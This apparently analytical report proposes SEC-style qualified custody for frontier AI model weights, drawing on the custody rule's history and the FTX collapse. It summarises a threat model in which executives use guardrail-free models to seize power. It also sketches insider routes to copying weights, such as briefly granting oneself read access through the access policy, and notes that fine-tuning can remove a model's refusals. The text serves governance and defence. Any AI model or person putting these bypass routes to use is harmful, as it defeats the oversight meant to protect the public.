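# Qualified custodian rules in finance as a model for third-party custody of AI model weights

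## What a custodian does, what model weights are, and why the two are compared

A qualified custodian is a bank, broker-dealer or other regulated institution that holds money and securities for the clients of an investment adviser, the person or firm those clients pay to manage or advise on their investments. The arrangement exists because an adviser who both manages and holds client money can take some of it and report that none is missing. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, raise a related problem. The executives of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, or "the laboratory" for short) control the weights, decide who may use them, and tell the outside world what the company is doing with them. A law could in principle require them to leave the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, with an outside body.

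### Four parties in place of two

When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, tightened its custody rule after the financial crisis, it cited recent cases of advisers accused of misusing client money (SEC 2010). It had accused the co-founder of one advisory firm of stealing more than $6 million from investors and falsifying the account statements that clients received. It had accused the sole owner of another, Stratum Wealth Management, of taking over $400,000 from one client's account over nearly a year to pay personal expenses, and of falsifying statements too. In five of the six cases it summarised, the people involved included an owner, founder or president of the firm. Internal controls do little to stop such people, because the staff who run the controls work for them.

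The custody rule, formally rule 206(4)-2 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, divides the work among four parties. The client owns the assets. The adviser decides what to buy and sell. The custodian holds the assets and writes to the client directly, so that the client has a record of the holdings that never passed through the adviser's hands. And once a year an independent accountant turns up, at a time the adviser does not know in advance, to check that the assets are there. Going by the SEC's *Supporting Statement* (2025), a summary that the agency prepared for a paperwork review, a registered adviser with custody must:

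- keep client money and securities with a qualified custodian;
- tell clients promptly where and how the custodian holds them and, if the adviser sends statements of its own, urge clients to compare the two sets;
- have a reasonable basis, after due inquiry, for believing that the custodian sends clients a statement at least every quarter, with all holdings and transactions;
- undergo the accountant's annual surprise examination;
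- obtain an accountant's report on the custodian's internal controls, if the custodian is the adviser itself or a related person (a firm that controls the adviser, answers to it, or shares an owner with it).

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an adviser who has custody of client assets without the required safeguards commits a fraudulent act, so the regulator does not have to show that anything was stolen.

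The SEC (2003) defined custody broadly, to cover an adviser who holds client assets "directly or indirectly" or has "any authority to obtain possession of them". An adviser who may sign cheques on a client's account therefore has custody, even without handling the money. An adviser who may only order trades does not, because the custodian is normally instructed to release cash only when the matching securities arrive, and securities only when the matching cash arrives. This arrangement, called delivery versus payment, lets the adviser make full use of the assets with little chance of stealing them. A custodian of model weights would have to find an equivalent.

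The rule is looser in practice than the list suggests. An investment fund can substitute an annual audit for the surprise examination if it sends the audited accounts to its investors. Advisers whose only custody is the power to deduct their fees are exempt from the examination, as are some whose client assets are held by an operationally independent related person. The SEC counted about 9,200 advisers that reported custody arrangements at the end of 2024. Of these, 1,875 underwent surprise examinations, including 386 that served as custodian for their own clients or had a related person do so. Self-custody, in which an adviser holds client assets itself, is therefore legal if the adviser qualifies as a custodian and undergoes extra checks. Business Law Today's *Congress and the SEC Should Enhance the Regulation of Investment Advisers* argues that the SEC should end self-custody and require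 an unaffiliated custodian. Independence matters even more for model weights, because a laboratory that moved its weights to a custodian it owned would change very little.

The rule took its present shape in stages:

- In 1962 the SEC adopted a first version to protect clients from an adviser's crimes or insolvency, and, as JD Supra describes it, advisers had to separate client securities from their own, mark them with the client's name and keep them somewhere reasonably safe.
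- In 2003 it made the qualified custodian compulsory for advisers with custody, wrote a definition of custody into the rule, and excused advisers from the surprise examination if the custodian sent statements straight to clients.
- In 2009, after a run of frauds that included Bernard Madoff's, it made the examination a general duty again, with exceptions, and added the internal control report.
- In October 2026 it proposed to loosen the rule, as Shaw (2026) reported in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, by sparing advisers the custody duties when they merely trade at their own discretion and by giving them a self-custody option for crypto.

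For four decades, the rule governed how advisers looked after client assets, and only then did it require them to place the assets with an outside custodian.

### What the weights are

An AI model is stored as a set of files full of numbers. During training, a program runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to improve the outputs. The numbers left at the end are the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Training such a model requires a very large budget and a building full of specialised chips, but copying it requires only a drive, a cable and some time.

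Possession matters because the files are nearly all that a user needs. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without the laboratory's filters and without appearing in its logs. They can also alter the model. Laboratories train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove those refusals while preserving the model's abilities.

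A laboratory can encrypt the stored files so that a thief who takes them without the key cannot use them. But running the model requires decrypting the weights, at least inside the machine, because the chips have to multiply the actual numbers with the user's input. (Methods exist to compute on encrypted numbers, but they require too much computation to have been used on models of this size.) A custodian therefore cannot simply lock the weights in a vault, as banks used to do with share certificates, unless the laboratory is willing to stop using the model.

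Weights also differ from money because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. If an adviser steals $400,000 from a client, a count of the client's assets will show the loss, but checking that the weights are still there would not reveal that someone had copied them.

A chief executive's access to a model matters mainly because the public may not have the same access. Laboratories use their newest models internally first, and may never release some of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and co-authors mostly at the research organisation Apollo Research, examines this practice. It calls the practice internal deployment, defined as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the most capable systems to stay internal, possibly for their whole working life, mainly for commercial reasons.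 AI researchers are a laboratory's scarcest labour, so a model that can do some of their work is very valuable inside the laboratory, where each improvement speeds up the next. Keeping the model internal also prevents competitors from studying it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public knows little about how companies use their internal models. This is part of the problem, because outsiders cannot object to a use of a model they have never heard of.

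### The argument about senior insiders

Most security planning focuses on foreign hackers and disloyal employees. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that it must also protect against the people at the top. They consider how a small group could seize political power using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, hacking and political strategy. AI systems at the time were far less capable than that.

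They reason that rival groups could keep one another in check if everybody had such systems, and that the danger comes when only a few people do. They see two ways this could happen inside a single company. First, as models grow more dangerous, access rules could tighten for ordinary staff, who lose the strongest capabilities, while a chief executive, who has enormous power over the company, demands unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity or reducing legal liability. Employees would find this hard to stop even if they wanted to. Second, AI systems could take over the research. Many researchers need access to powerful models today because they do that work, but once it is automated, a handful of executives could be the only people with access.

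Guardrail-free models are central to this worry, because a model that refuses to help with a coup is of limited use to someone planning one. According to Forethought, employees already work with versions that have few guardrails. Senior executives may have access to such models or be able to demand it, so Forethought concludes that security must be "robust to even the most senior insiders". It suggests that the company could put guardrail-free models behind an interface that logs and monitors every use, require several people to approve access, or avoid training such models in the first place. The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training, store it in several safe places, and check regularly that the weights still match it. This would reveal whether anyone had tampered with the model to give it a hidden loyalty. Forethought concedes that fine-tuning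 leaves a gap in these measures, because technical staff constantly fine-tune models for their research and any such run could produce a model without guardrails.

An executive who can demand access can presumably also demand an end to the safeguards. Forethought accepts that this risk is real but still thinks the safeguards are worth having, partly because one leader cannot remove all of them alone. A government cannot by itself rewrite the terms on which a company supplies it with AI, and a leader who abolishes transparency or shared decision-making takes something away from other powerful people, who may resist. Even where a leader could remove a safeguard alone, a coalition of others might preserve it, and the leader has no good excuse for removing one that takes little of researchers' time. Forethought also suspects that many people who would seize power are opportunists, who would act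 if they happened to have the means but would not fight through a series of obstacles to get them. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to support protections now, in case it is someone else.

These reasons are not equally strong when applied to weights. The one about opportunists is a guess about motives, though a reasonable one, and financial regulation rests on something similar. The SEC acknowledged that no set of requirements would prevent all fraud by advisers or custodians; it hoped to deter some and catch the rest sooner, while the losses were still small. Early detection helps less with weights. An adviser may drain an account over months, but a copied model is a complete loss on the first day, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The argument therefore depends more on the claim that some safeguards are beyond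 a single leader's reach. A company's internal measures do badly by that standard, because a chief executive who needs two colleagues' approval can replace them. Requiring approval from an outside body with its own legal duty is one way to meet the standard. This is the natural next step in the argument, though it extends what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out.

The evidence also differs. The SEC had evidence of several actual thefts when it tightened its rule in 2009, whereas the case for guarding weights against executives rests on what their position would allow them to do.

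### Custody, escrow and audit

Two other arrangements resemble custody, but a law that required either one instead would not address the problem. Under custody, the asset cannot move unless the holder acts. For example, a client's shares stay at a bank if the bank declines to transfer them.

Escrow means leaving a copy with a third party, who releases it if a stated event occurs. A hospital that depends on specialised software may fear that the supplier will go bankrupt, so the supplier deposits the source code with an agent, who will give it to the hospital if that happens. The supplier keeps its own copy and can use it freely. A laboratory that placed its weights in escrow would ensure that the model could remain available if the company failed, but its chief executive could still open the original files at any time.

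An accountant who examines an adviser's client accounts may discover that $6 million is missing, but only after the loss has happened. An audit of model weights may not discover the loss at all. The fingerprint check is a good test for tampering, because changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, but a match shows only that nobody has altered this copy. It does not show whether somebody has made another. The custody rule uses audits to support custody, and it would make sense to do the same for weights.

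A deeper difference is who owns the asset. A financial custodian guards property for its owner against the owner's agent. A laboratory owns its weights, so a weights custodian, meaning an independent body that holds the weights or the keys needed to decrypt them, would be guarding them against their owner for the benefit of the public. In finance, clients check their quarterly statements and complain when they look wrong. The public would have no account with the weights custodian and receive no statements, so someone else would have to do that checking.

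The question is whether a law can make an outside holder's consent necessary for access to the weights of the most capable AI models, on terms that the AI company's executives cannot change. Consent is necessary only if the company has no unlocked copy on its own servers. The law would have to cover unmonitored use of a running model as well as possession of the files, because an executive with a private login to a model without guardrails could do about as much as with a stolen copy. The terms would have to come from a statute or a licence, because a company can usually end a contract with a custodian. Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme of this kind. Custody of client assets is established law, and measures such as multi-party approval are published proposals for AI companies. Combining the two is an extrapolation from the financial rule, and the first step, as in that rule,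 is to find out who can already reach the asset.

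## Finding who can reach the assets and keeping them apart: the lesson of FTX

A rule that covers only the people holding an asset misses many of the people who can take it. The SEC's first custody rule, in 1962, had this gap because it didn't define custody, which then meant physically holding paper securities certificates. The broader 2003 definition also covers any authority to obtain possession. The Code of Federal Regulations gives three examples: possession, authority to withdraw assets, and a legal position that gives access to them.

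### Three ways to have custody

An adviser who holds a client's cash or share certificate has custody of it, even if only for an afternoon, because it could go missing in that time. If a client sends a certificate by mistake, the adviser can avoid custody by returning it to the sender within three business days, but not by forwarding it to the custodian. Holding a cheque that the client has made out to somebody else does not count as custody.

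An adviser can have authority to withdraw a client's money through a power of attorney over the account or through permission to deduct its own fee. Several commenters asked the SEC (2003) to leave fee deduction out of the definition of custody. The agency refused because clients would then have lost the quarterly statements that let them check whether the adviser had taken more than its fee.

A firm can also have custody because of a role it holds. The general partner of an investment fund can dispose of the fund's assets even if nobody has given it a password or a power of attorney, and a trustee has similar power over a trust's assets. If an employee of an advisory firm becomes trustee for a client, the firm generally has custody, according to the SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2017), a set of informal answers from the agency's staff. There is an exception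 for appointments that result from a family or personal relationship, but a friendship that grew out of years of advising the client does not qualify.

An adviser also has custody if a related person holds the assets in connection with the adviser's services, so it cannot avoid the definition by using a related company. To determine who is related, the rule presumes that every executive officer controls the firm and that anyone who can vote at least 25 percent of a class of its shares does too.

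### Custody that nobody noticed

Some clients give their adviser the login to a pension account so the adviser can adjust the investments. If the login also allows withdrawals, or transfers to an account in another name, the adviser has custody. SEC staff base this on what the password permits, even if the adviser has only ever used it to adjust investments.

A contract can also give an adviser custody. The adviser is normally not a party to the client's agreement with the custodian, but some of these agreements let the adviser instruct the custodian to move money, for example by wire. In February 2017 SEC staff warned that such a clause could give custody to an adviser that had never wanted it, which they called inadvertent custody. The Investment Adviser Association, the advisers' trade body, replied that an adviser's own contract with the client limits what it may do, whatever the custodian's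 agreement allows. This may be legally correct, but a custodian that has seen only its own agreement would still pay out. In 2018 the staff made a partial concession. An adviser that has no copy of the agreement, and no reason to know what it contains, need not comply with the rule solely because of such a clause. The concession does not cover an adviser that recommended, requested or required the custodian.

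The staff's most useful answer for model weights concerns a client's postal address. Advisers often have authority to tell the custodian to send money to the client at the address on file. The staff do not treat this as custody, since the money can only go to its owner, provided the client has authorised it in writing and the adviser has no power to open accounts for the client or change the address. An adviser who could change the address could send the money anywhere. The staff allow the adviser to have that power if the custodian sends notice of any change to the old address, because the client can then object.

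### How accounts must be titled

The rule also allows only two ways to title an account. The custodian can give every client an individual account in the client's own name, or it can use an account in the adviser's name, marked as agent or trustee, that holds nothing except client assets. An adviser may therefore pool several clients' assets in one account but may not add its own.

An account's label matters most when the adviser goes bankrupt. Creditors will claim whatever appears to belong to the firm, and an account that names the clients, or names the firm only as their agent, is evidence that the money is not the firm's. Segregation also makes theft easier to see, because any payment from a client account to the adviser needs an explanation, whereas a payment from a mixed account could come from the firm's own money, for rent or salaries, or from clients' savings.

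### What happened at FTX

FTX was a crypto exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. Customers deposited money and crypto there to trade. Bankman-Fried had also founded Alameda Research, a trading firm with an account on the exchange. FTX was not an investment adviser, so the custody rule did not apply to it, but under its terms of service customers kept ownership of their crypto. In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and on November 11 it filed for bankruptcy.

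John Ray, who had overseen the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, took over as chief executive of FTX. He told the court that he had never seen such a "complete failure" of corporate control (Chapman, 2022, *FTX’s new CEO worked on Enron’s bankruptcy but he’s still never seen*). A month later, he told Congress that senior managers could access the systems that stored customer assets, and that no security controls prevented them from redirecting those assets (Ray, 2022).

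His team later published several investigations on behalf of the bankrupt companies, known as the debtors. The second, which The Block summarised, found that FTX had mixed customer deposits with company money from the day the exchange opened, at the direction of its senior executives. It put the amount owed to customers at about $8.7 billion.

Some of the mixing took place in bank accounts. According to the SEC's complaint against Bankman-Fried, customers depositing dollars on FTX sent them for years to accounts that Alameda controlled. The accounts were in the name of Alameda, which was spending the money, or of a subsidiary called North Dimension, whose name hid the connection. Under the custody rule's titling requirement, the accounts would have had to show that the money belonged to customers.

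FTX's software gave Alameda further privileges. Ordinary customers could not withdraw more than their accounts contained, and the software automatically sold their positions if losses exceeded their collateral. CryptoPotato reported that Nishad Singh, the director of engineering, changed the code to let Alameda withdraw unlimited crypto. A week later, he allegedly changed it again to exempt Alameda from the automatic sales. Gary Wang, FTX's other co-founder, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that Alameda had a $65 billion credit line. Alameda took customers' money through ordinary withdrawals, which the altered software allowed.

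FTX was also careless with its private keys. A private key is a secret number that lets anyone who has it transfer a crypto asset, usually irreversibly. A careful exchange keeps most of its assets in cold wallets, whose keys are kept offline, and only a small working balance in hot wallets, which are online. FTX kept almost everything in hot wallets and did not require more than one person to sign a transfer, according to a summary of the debtors' first report carried by Binance, a rival exchange. The key to one wallet holding more than $100 million was stored in unencrypted text. Many other keys had no proper backup, so if FTX had lost one, it would probably have lost the assets for good. The Block reported that somebody stole $432 million on the night of the bankruptcy. By April 2023 the debtors had moved $1.4 billion of crypto into cold storage and were still looking for another $1.7 billion.

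Colleagues could not easily object. *FTX execs ‘joked internally’ about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) reported the debtors' finding that FTX's executives had also "stifled dissent". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

Customers eventually recovered more than expected. By the middle of 2023, Ray's team had recovered about $7 billion in liquid assets, according to the crypto critics Castor and Gerard. The bankruptcy plan approved the following year promised most customers the full dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, when crypto prices were low, plus interest. The *Second Interim Report and Accounts of the Joint Official Liquidators* (2025), a filing about the group's Bahamian unit, FTX Digital Markets, shows that the liquidators were still handling claims and distributions in December 2025.

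### The units that kept customer assets separate

According to Castor and Gerard, FTX's units in Japan, Cyprus and Singapore properly segregated customers' funds. The debtors' second report left out these units. Japanese law requires a crypto exchange to keep customers' assets apart from its own and to hold nearly all of the crypto in cold wallets. Customers of FTX Japan began withdrawing their assets in February 2023, while customers of the main exchange were waiting for the bankruptcy court.

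The Commodity Futures Trading Commission required LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange that FTX had bought in 2021, to keep customer property separate. LedgerX stayed out of FTX's bankruptcy, and the commission's chair told senators in December 2022 that LedgerX customers' assets were safe.

The comparison is loose, because these units were small and LedgerX had systems and staff from before the purchase. Still, the whole group had the same owner, and customers of the main exchange had also been promised that their assets were theirs. The most likely reason for the difference is that regulators could check whether the Japanese and American units really kept the assets separate.

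The custody rule did apply to investment advisers who kept their clients' assets at FTX. Galois Capital, a Florida adviser, ran a private fund that invested mainly in crypto. It held some of the fund's assets in trading accounts at FTX and other platforms that were not qualified custodians, and the fund lost about half its assets when FTX collapsed. In September 2024 the SEC brought a case against Galois for breaching the custody rule and for misleading investors about the notice they had to give before withdrawing. Galois settled for $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

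Galois broke the rule by leaving the assets with an unqualified holder, and would have broken it even if FTX had survived. The SEC did not accuse Galois of taking anything. The rule was already in force when Galois opened those accounts, but the SEC penalized it almost two years after the loss. A law on model weights would have the same weakness if nobody checked where the weights were until something had gone wrong.

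### The "possession or control" test

In February 2023, three months after FTX failed, the SEC voted four to one to propose replacing the custody rule. The proposal, *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023), would have extended the rule from money and securities to everything in a client's account, including crypto, art and lumber. It would also have defined what a custodian must do to count as holding an asset. The existing rule requires a custodian to "maintain" client assets, which leaves this unclear. Custodians sometimes list assets they do not hold on a client's statement as a favour to the client, but this does not protect the client.

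The SEC proposed that the custodian must have "possession or control", and defined this by what happens when an asset changes hands. Three things had to be true:

- the custodian must take part in any change in the asset's beneficial ownership, meaning a change in who is entitled to it, whoever's name is on the papers;
- the custodian's participation must be what carries the transaction out;
- the change cannot happen without the custodian's involvement.

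An adviser acting alone could then do nothing with the assets. The main FTX exchange could not have met this test with an outside custodian, because no person had to approve Alameda's withdrawals, which only had to pass through FTX's own software.

Crypto made the definition harder to apply. If a bank has a share certificate in its vault, nobody else has it. But Walker and Maitra (2023), in *Crypto Asset Custody by Investment Advisers After the SEC’s Proposed Safeguarding Rule*, pointed out that controlling a crypto asset does not prove that nobody else controls it, because several people may have the same private key. The SEC accepted that exclusive control would be difficult to prove and did not insist on it. A custodian would meet the definition if it generated the keys and kept them so that the adviser could not transfer the asset without the custodian. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in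 *SEC Proposes Sweeping Expansion of Custody Rule* (2023), thought that a custodian might also meet the definition by holding one of several keys, if every transfer needed that key.

Model weights pose the same difficulty, and the SEC's answer suggests how to deal with it. A custodian that generates a key knows the key's whole history, whereas a client that generates a key and hands it over may have kept a copy. Laboratories generate their own weights, so a custodian that received the finished files would not know what copies had already been made. It would need to be in place before training finished, and preferably before it began. The SEC's wording would also have to change, because copying weights does not change who owns them, and a test based on changes in ownership would therefore miss copying, the main danger. For weights, the test would have to be that no one can make a new readable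 copy, or give anyone new the ability to use one, without the custodian's participation. One way to arrange this, discussed in a later section, is for the custodian to hold the decryption keys.

### Why the proposal met resistance

Advisers objected above all to the contracts. Each adviser would have had to sign an agreement with its clients' custodians and obtain written assurances from them, such as a promise to compensate clients for the custodian's negligence. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Letter to SEC on Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets Proposal* (2023) described this as restructuring potentially millions of private contracts. Custodians would have to negotiate thousands of custom agreements, and might respond by dropping smaller advisers or charging those advisers' clients more. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted that the SEC had allowed only one hour for each side to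 prepare an agreement. The association also opposed treating the power to trade as custody, which a later section discusses.

Instead of the contracts, the association suggested that each adviser adopt written internal controls suited to the risks of each kind of asset, while still using a qualified custodian where appropriate. This would cost less and adapt more easily. Such controls offer reasonable protection against carelessness and dishonest junior staff, but much less against a dishonest owner, who could ignore or rewrite them, as happened with FTX's software.

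Banks complained of liability for events they could not control. In a letter titled *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets*, the American Bankers Association and three other industry groups asked the SEC not to hold banks liable for the insolvency of another custodian further down the chain. The groups also objected to segregating client cash and pointed out that the SEC had identified no significant loss of traditional assets in bank custody.

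Hester Peirce, the only dissenter at the SEC, warned in *Statement on Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets Proposal* (2023) that the rule would cover more crypto assets while probably reducing the number of custodians qualified to hold them. Investors might then have to move assets from a company with good security only because it did not qualify. She also doubted whether the SEC could impose terms on custodians it does not regulate.

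Walker and Maitra raised a problem that banks with share certificates seldom face. The owner of a share receives dividends while it sits in a vault, but some crypto assets earn income or carry a vote only if the holder uses them, which can mean moving them out of custody. They argued that advisers should be able to hold such assets themselves if they met certain standards. (Walker was chief compliance officer at Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in crypto, and so had an interest in the answer.)

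The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others, so the possession-or-control test never became law. Tang and Schmieder's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules* (2025) reports that the SEC gave no reason. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* explains that any further attempt would have to start from a new proposal.

Its defeat is fairly weak evidence about whether such a test would suit model weights. Much of the opposition came from firms with a huge number of existing contracts to renegotiate, while a weights rule would start with a few laboratories and no custody market. But two of the objections also apply to weights. There may be too few organizations able to guard weights well, and weights, like the crypto assets Walker and Maitra had in mind, are worth little if nobody can use them.

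### Who has custody at a laboratory

No law yet classifies anyone at a frontier developer in this way, so the table below applies the financial definition by analogy. The second column describes common arrangements, which differ between companies.

| Position | Usual route to the weights | Closest part of the definition | Custody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can order staff to grant access or hand over a copy, even without a personal login | A legal position that brings access, like a general partner's | Yes, unless someone outside the company can refuse the order |
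| Infrastructure administrator | Can read storage, reset passwords and restore backups | Possession and authority to withdraw | Yes |
| Researcher | Loads the weights into experiments and saves altered versions | Possession, if the files can leave the controlled system | Yes if able to copy the files out; otherwise only a user |
| Cloud host | Owns the machines and disks, and sometimes manages the encryption keys | Possession | Yes if it can read the unencrypted weights; no if it stores only encrypted files and has no key |
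| Editor of the access policy | Can give read access to any account, including a personal one | Authority to obtain possession | Yes, even without ever having opened a file |

The chief executive's entry needs the largest adjustment. In finance, custody belongs to the advisory firm, and the rule counts the access of employees and related persons as the firm's. The regulator seldom needs to know which individual could have moved the money. With weights the individual matters, because the danger is that one or two people might use the company's access for themselves. A rule for weights therefore also has to count the company's access as belonging to whoever gives the company orders. Someone who checked only a typical laboratory's login records might find no trace of the chief executive and conclude that the post carried no access.

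Researchers are the hardest to classify. A researcher who sends questions to a model and receives text is roughly like an adviser who may order trades but cannot withdraw assets, while one who trains the model further normally works with the files themselves. Laboratories could let researchers run such experiments inside a system that never releases the files, so that they would not have custody. Those researchers might still be able to alter the model, for example by removing its guardrails, and the law would have to address that separately because the financial definition of custody concerns only possession.

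Much of an AI laboratory's work runs through automated accounts, such as the one that copies a new model to the machines that serve it. The credentials for these accounts are the counterpart of stored passwords. They sit in configuration files, and anyone who can read an account's file can do whatever the account can do. An inventory that lists only people would miss these accounts. A cloud agreement might also allow the provider's support engineers to open a customer's storage in an emergency, and the laboratory's security team may never have read that clause.

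It is not in itself a problem for many people to have custody, since the SEC's rule permits custody but attaches duties to it. A rule for model weights could do the same by requiring everyone with custody either to work under outside checks or to lose the access that gives them custody.

### Which copies a rule must cover

An adviser's client has one balance, wherever the custodian keeps it. A laboratory has many copies of the same model, and a rule that covered only the official one would leave the others available to anyone who knew where they were. An inventory would have to include at least:

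- Checkpoints. Training software saves the weights at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint from the end of the main training run has most of the finished model's knowledge, and the laboratory has usually not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests.
- Serving copies. Every group of chips that answers users needs the weights in its memory, and a popular model runs on many such groups in several data centres. Engineers often compress these copies by rounding the numbers.
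- Backups. Storage systems make some of these automatically, and they can survive after someone has deleted the original.
- Fine-tuned versions. Laboratories make them for products, customers and experiments, and the guardrail-free models are among them. Some consist only of a small file of changes, which is useless without the original weights.
- Copies outside the company, such as those that a cloud partner runs for its own customers.

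The register would have to record which model each copy came from, who made it, where it is and when it was deleted. A list of fingerprints would not be enough, because compressing a model by rounding its weights changes the fingerprint completely, and the copy would look like an unrelated file.

It is harder to decide whether custody rules should cover distilled models. A laboratory can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it some of the larger model's abilities without any of its weights. Rules that covered all such models would take in many cheap commercial products, but if the rules exempted them all, someone could distil a dangerous ability into a file that no custodian held. Coverage should probably depend on what a distilled model can do, regardless of which model it was distilled from.

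Segregation would make the register much easier to keep. Weights often share storage with other data, though they do not blend together as dollars do. Hundreds of engineers may have good reason to log in to that storage, and a large transfer out of it attracts as little attention as a payment from a mixed bank account. Covered weights could instead go into dedicated storage, labeled by model and version, with accounts that give access to nothing else. An unexpected transfer out of that storage would then need an explanation.

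Deleting spare copies also helps, up to a point. FTX's missing backups of its keys show that an owner can lose an asset without theft. A fire could destroy a laboratory's only copy of a model, and with it an enormous investment, so a rule should set a minimum number of backups and limit who can read them.

### Why the power to change permissions is custody

An access policy determines which accounts can read which files. Suppose an engineer can edit the policy but has no permission to read the weights. On Tuesday the engineer adds that permission, downloads the files, and removes the permission. Copying a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection would take about 27 minutes. An inspector who listed everyone with read access on Monday and again on Wednesday would not find the engineer on either list.

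The financial definition of custody already covers this person, who has authority to obtain possession but has not used it yet. By the same reasoning, the SEC staff says that an adviser who can send money only to the client's address does not have custody unless the adviser can also change that address. At FTX, someone changed the code that determined what Alameda could withdraw, and every later withdrawal depended on that change.

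Counting this power as custody has a drawback, because many people have some form of it. They include help-desk staff who reset passwords, engineers who maintain the software that copies models to servers, and the outside supplier of the company's login system. Managers who can instruct any of these people, or replace them with someone more willing, have it too. If everyone on this list needed close supervision, ordinary maintenance would slow down, and a laboratory might reasonably complain, as advisers did in 2023, that the definition covered the whole business.

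Financial practice suggests two ways to narrow it. One is notice, like the letter sent to a client's old address. Notice works for money because the client may have time to stop the payment. For weights, notice would come too late unless the change took effect only after a delay long enough for someone outside the company to read the notice and object.

A consent requirement could also limit who has custody. In 2023 the SEC asked whether an adviser who serves as a trustee should be excluded from the definition of custody if no trustee could move the assets without the prior written consent of another trustee unrelated to the adviser. The same exception would suit a laboratory. If an engineer's changes to the access policy take effect only when an outside custodian agrees, neither the engineer nor the engineer's manager has authority to obtain the weights. A laboratory could therefore shorten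 its list of people with custody by giving up the power to change permissions on its own.

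## Choosing a custodian and planning for its failure

If changes to the access policy require an outside custodian's agreement, the custodian must be competent enough not to lose the keys and independent enough to refuse a change. Financial regulators mostly solved this problem by choosing institutions that somebody else already supervised.

### Who qualifies

The Code of Federal Regulations lists four kinds of qualified custodian:

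- Banks, and savings associations with federally insured deposits. Banking regulators examine them and set the minimum capital they must hold. Shares that a bank keeps for a customer remain the customer's property if the bank fails. A cash deposit is only a debt that the bank owes, but federal insurance generally covers the first $250,000.
- Registered broker-dealers, if they hold client assets in customer accounts. They must keep customers' fully paid securities apart from their own. If a broker fails and assets are missing, an industry-funded scheme covers up to $500,000 per customer.
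- Futures commission merchants, the firms that handle trades in futures contracts. They must also separate customers' money but have no comparable insurance, and under the custody rule they may hold only clients' cash and securities connected with futures trading.
- Foreign financial institutions that customarily hold assets for customers and keep those assets apart from their own. The definition sets no minimum capital and does not require a supervisor.

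The SEC said in its 2009 release that clients and advisers customarily used the kinds of institutions that qualify as custodians, and that regulators already oversaw their custody work. The SEC could therefore rely on examiners and capital rules that existed for other reasons. Nobody examines companies on how well they look after model weights, so a weights law would have to create a supervisor as well as a custody duty. The law should also leave out anything like the rule's fourth category, foreign financial institutions, because it would let a laboratory pick a custodian in whichever country supervised custodians least.

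The custody rule exempts some privately issued securities from the custodian requirement. These securities have no certificate, only the issuer or its agent records who owns them, and nobody can transfer them without the consent of the issuer or the other holders. For these securities, the SEC accepts the need for a third party's consent in place of a custodian. An investment fund can use the exemption only if it undergoes an annual audit and sends the audited accounts to its investors.

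### When the custodian belongs to the adviser

Bernard Madoff's firm held its clients' supposed investments itself, and one of the SEC's aims in 2009 was to encourage advisers to use independent custodians.

If an adviser uses its own custody business, or a sister company's, the accountant who carries out the surprise examination must belong to a firm that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US supervisor of auditors, registers and regularly inspects. The adviser must also obtain an internal control report within six months and at least once a year after that. For this report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the custodian's safeguards are well designed and work, and verifies that the assets match the records of a custodian outside the group. This is fairly easy for shares, because a broker's holdings normally appear in the books of a central depository. Weights have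 no central depository, so a laboratory's in-house custodian would have no outside records to check against.

An adviser can skip the surprise examination if it has custody only through a related person and that related person is "operationally independent". The rule presumes that it is not, unless all of these conditions hold:

- the adviser's creditors have no claim on the client assets;
- the adviser's staff cannot reach the assets, directly or indirectly, and have no other opportunity to misappropriate them;
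- the adviser's staff and the custodian's staff with access to the assets do not answer to the same supervisors;
- the adviser's staff hold no position at the custodian and do not share its premises.

Even then, the exemption does not apply if some other circumstance could reasonably be expected to compromise the custodian's independence. The adviser needs the internal control report whether or not the exemption applies.

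These conditions mostly concern daily contact between portfolio managers and custody clerks, so they make sense for a large financial group where the two staffs work in separate buildings. The chief executive of a laboratory could satisfy every item on the list by using a subsidiary across town, and still have the power to replace its directors. A court might count this power among the "other circumstances", but a weights law shouldn't leave that to a court.

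The same rule contains a stricter independence test. A client may appoint an "independent representative" to receive the custodian's notices and statements. The representative must have a duty to act in the client's best interest, must not share control with the adviser, and must have had no material business relationship with the adviser in the past two years. Oddly, the person who receives the statements must be more independent than the company that holds the money. For custodians of model weights, the stricter test is the better starting point, though it would need an exception for custody fees.

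### How state trust companies became custodians

A state trust company has a state licence to hold and manage property for others. It has long been unclear whether such a company counts as a "bank" under the custody rule. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) explains that, to meet the definition, a substantial part of the company's business must consist of taking deposits or exercising fiduciary powers similar to a national bank's. A state or federal banking authority must also supervise and examine the company, and nobody may operate it to evade the law. Lawyers had to apply this definition to each company separately.

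Crypto made the question urgent. Broker-dealers largely stayed out of crypto custody, partly because a 2020 SEC framework limited the firms that used it to digital securities. Banks held back because their regulators had warned them about the risks and wanted them to ask before starting. Trust companies took the business instead.

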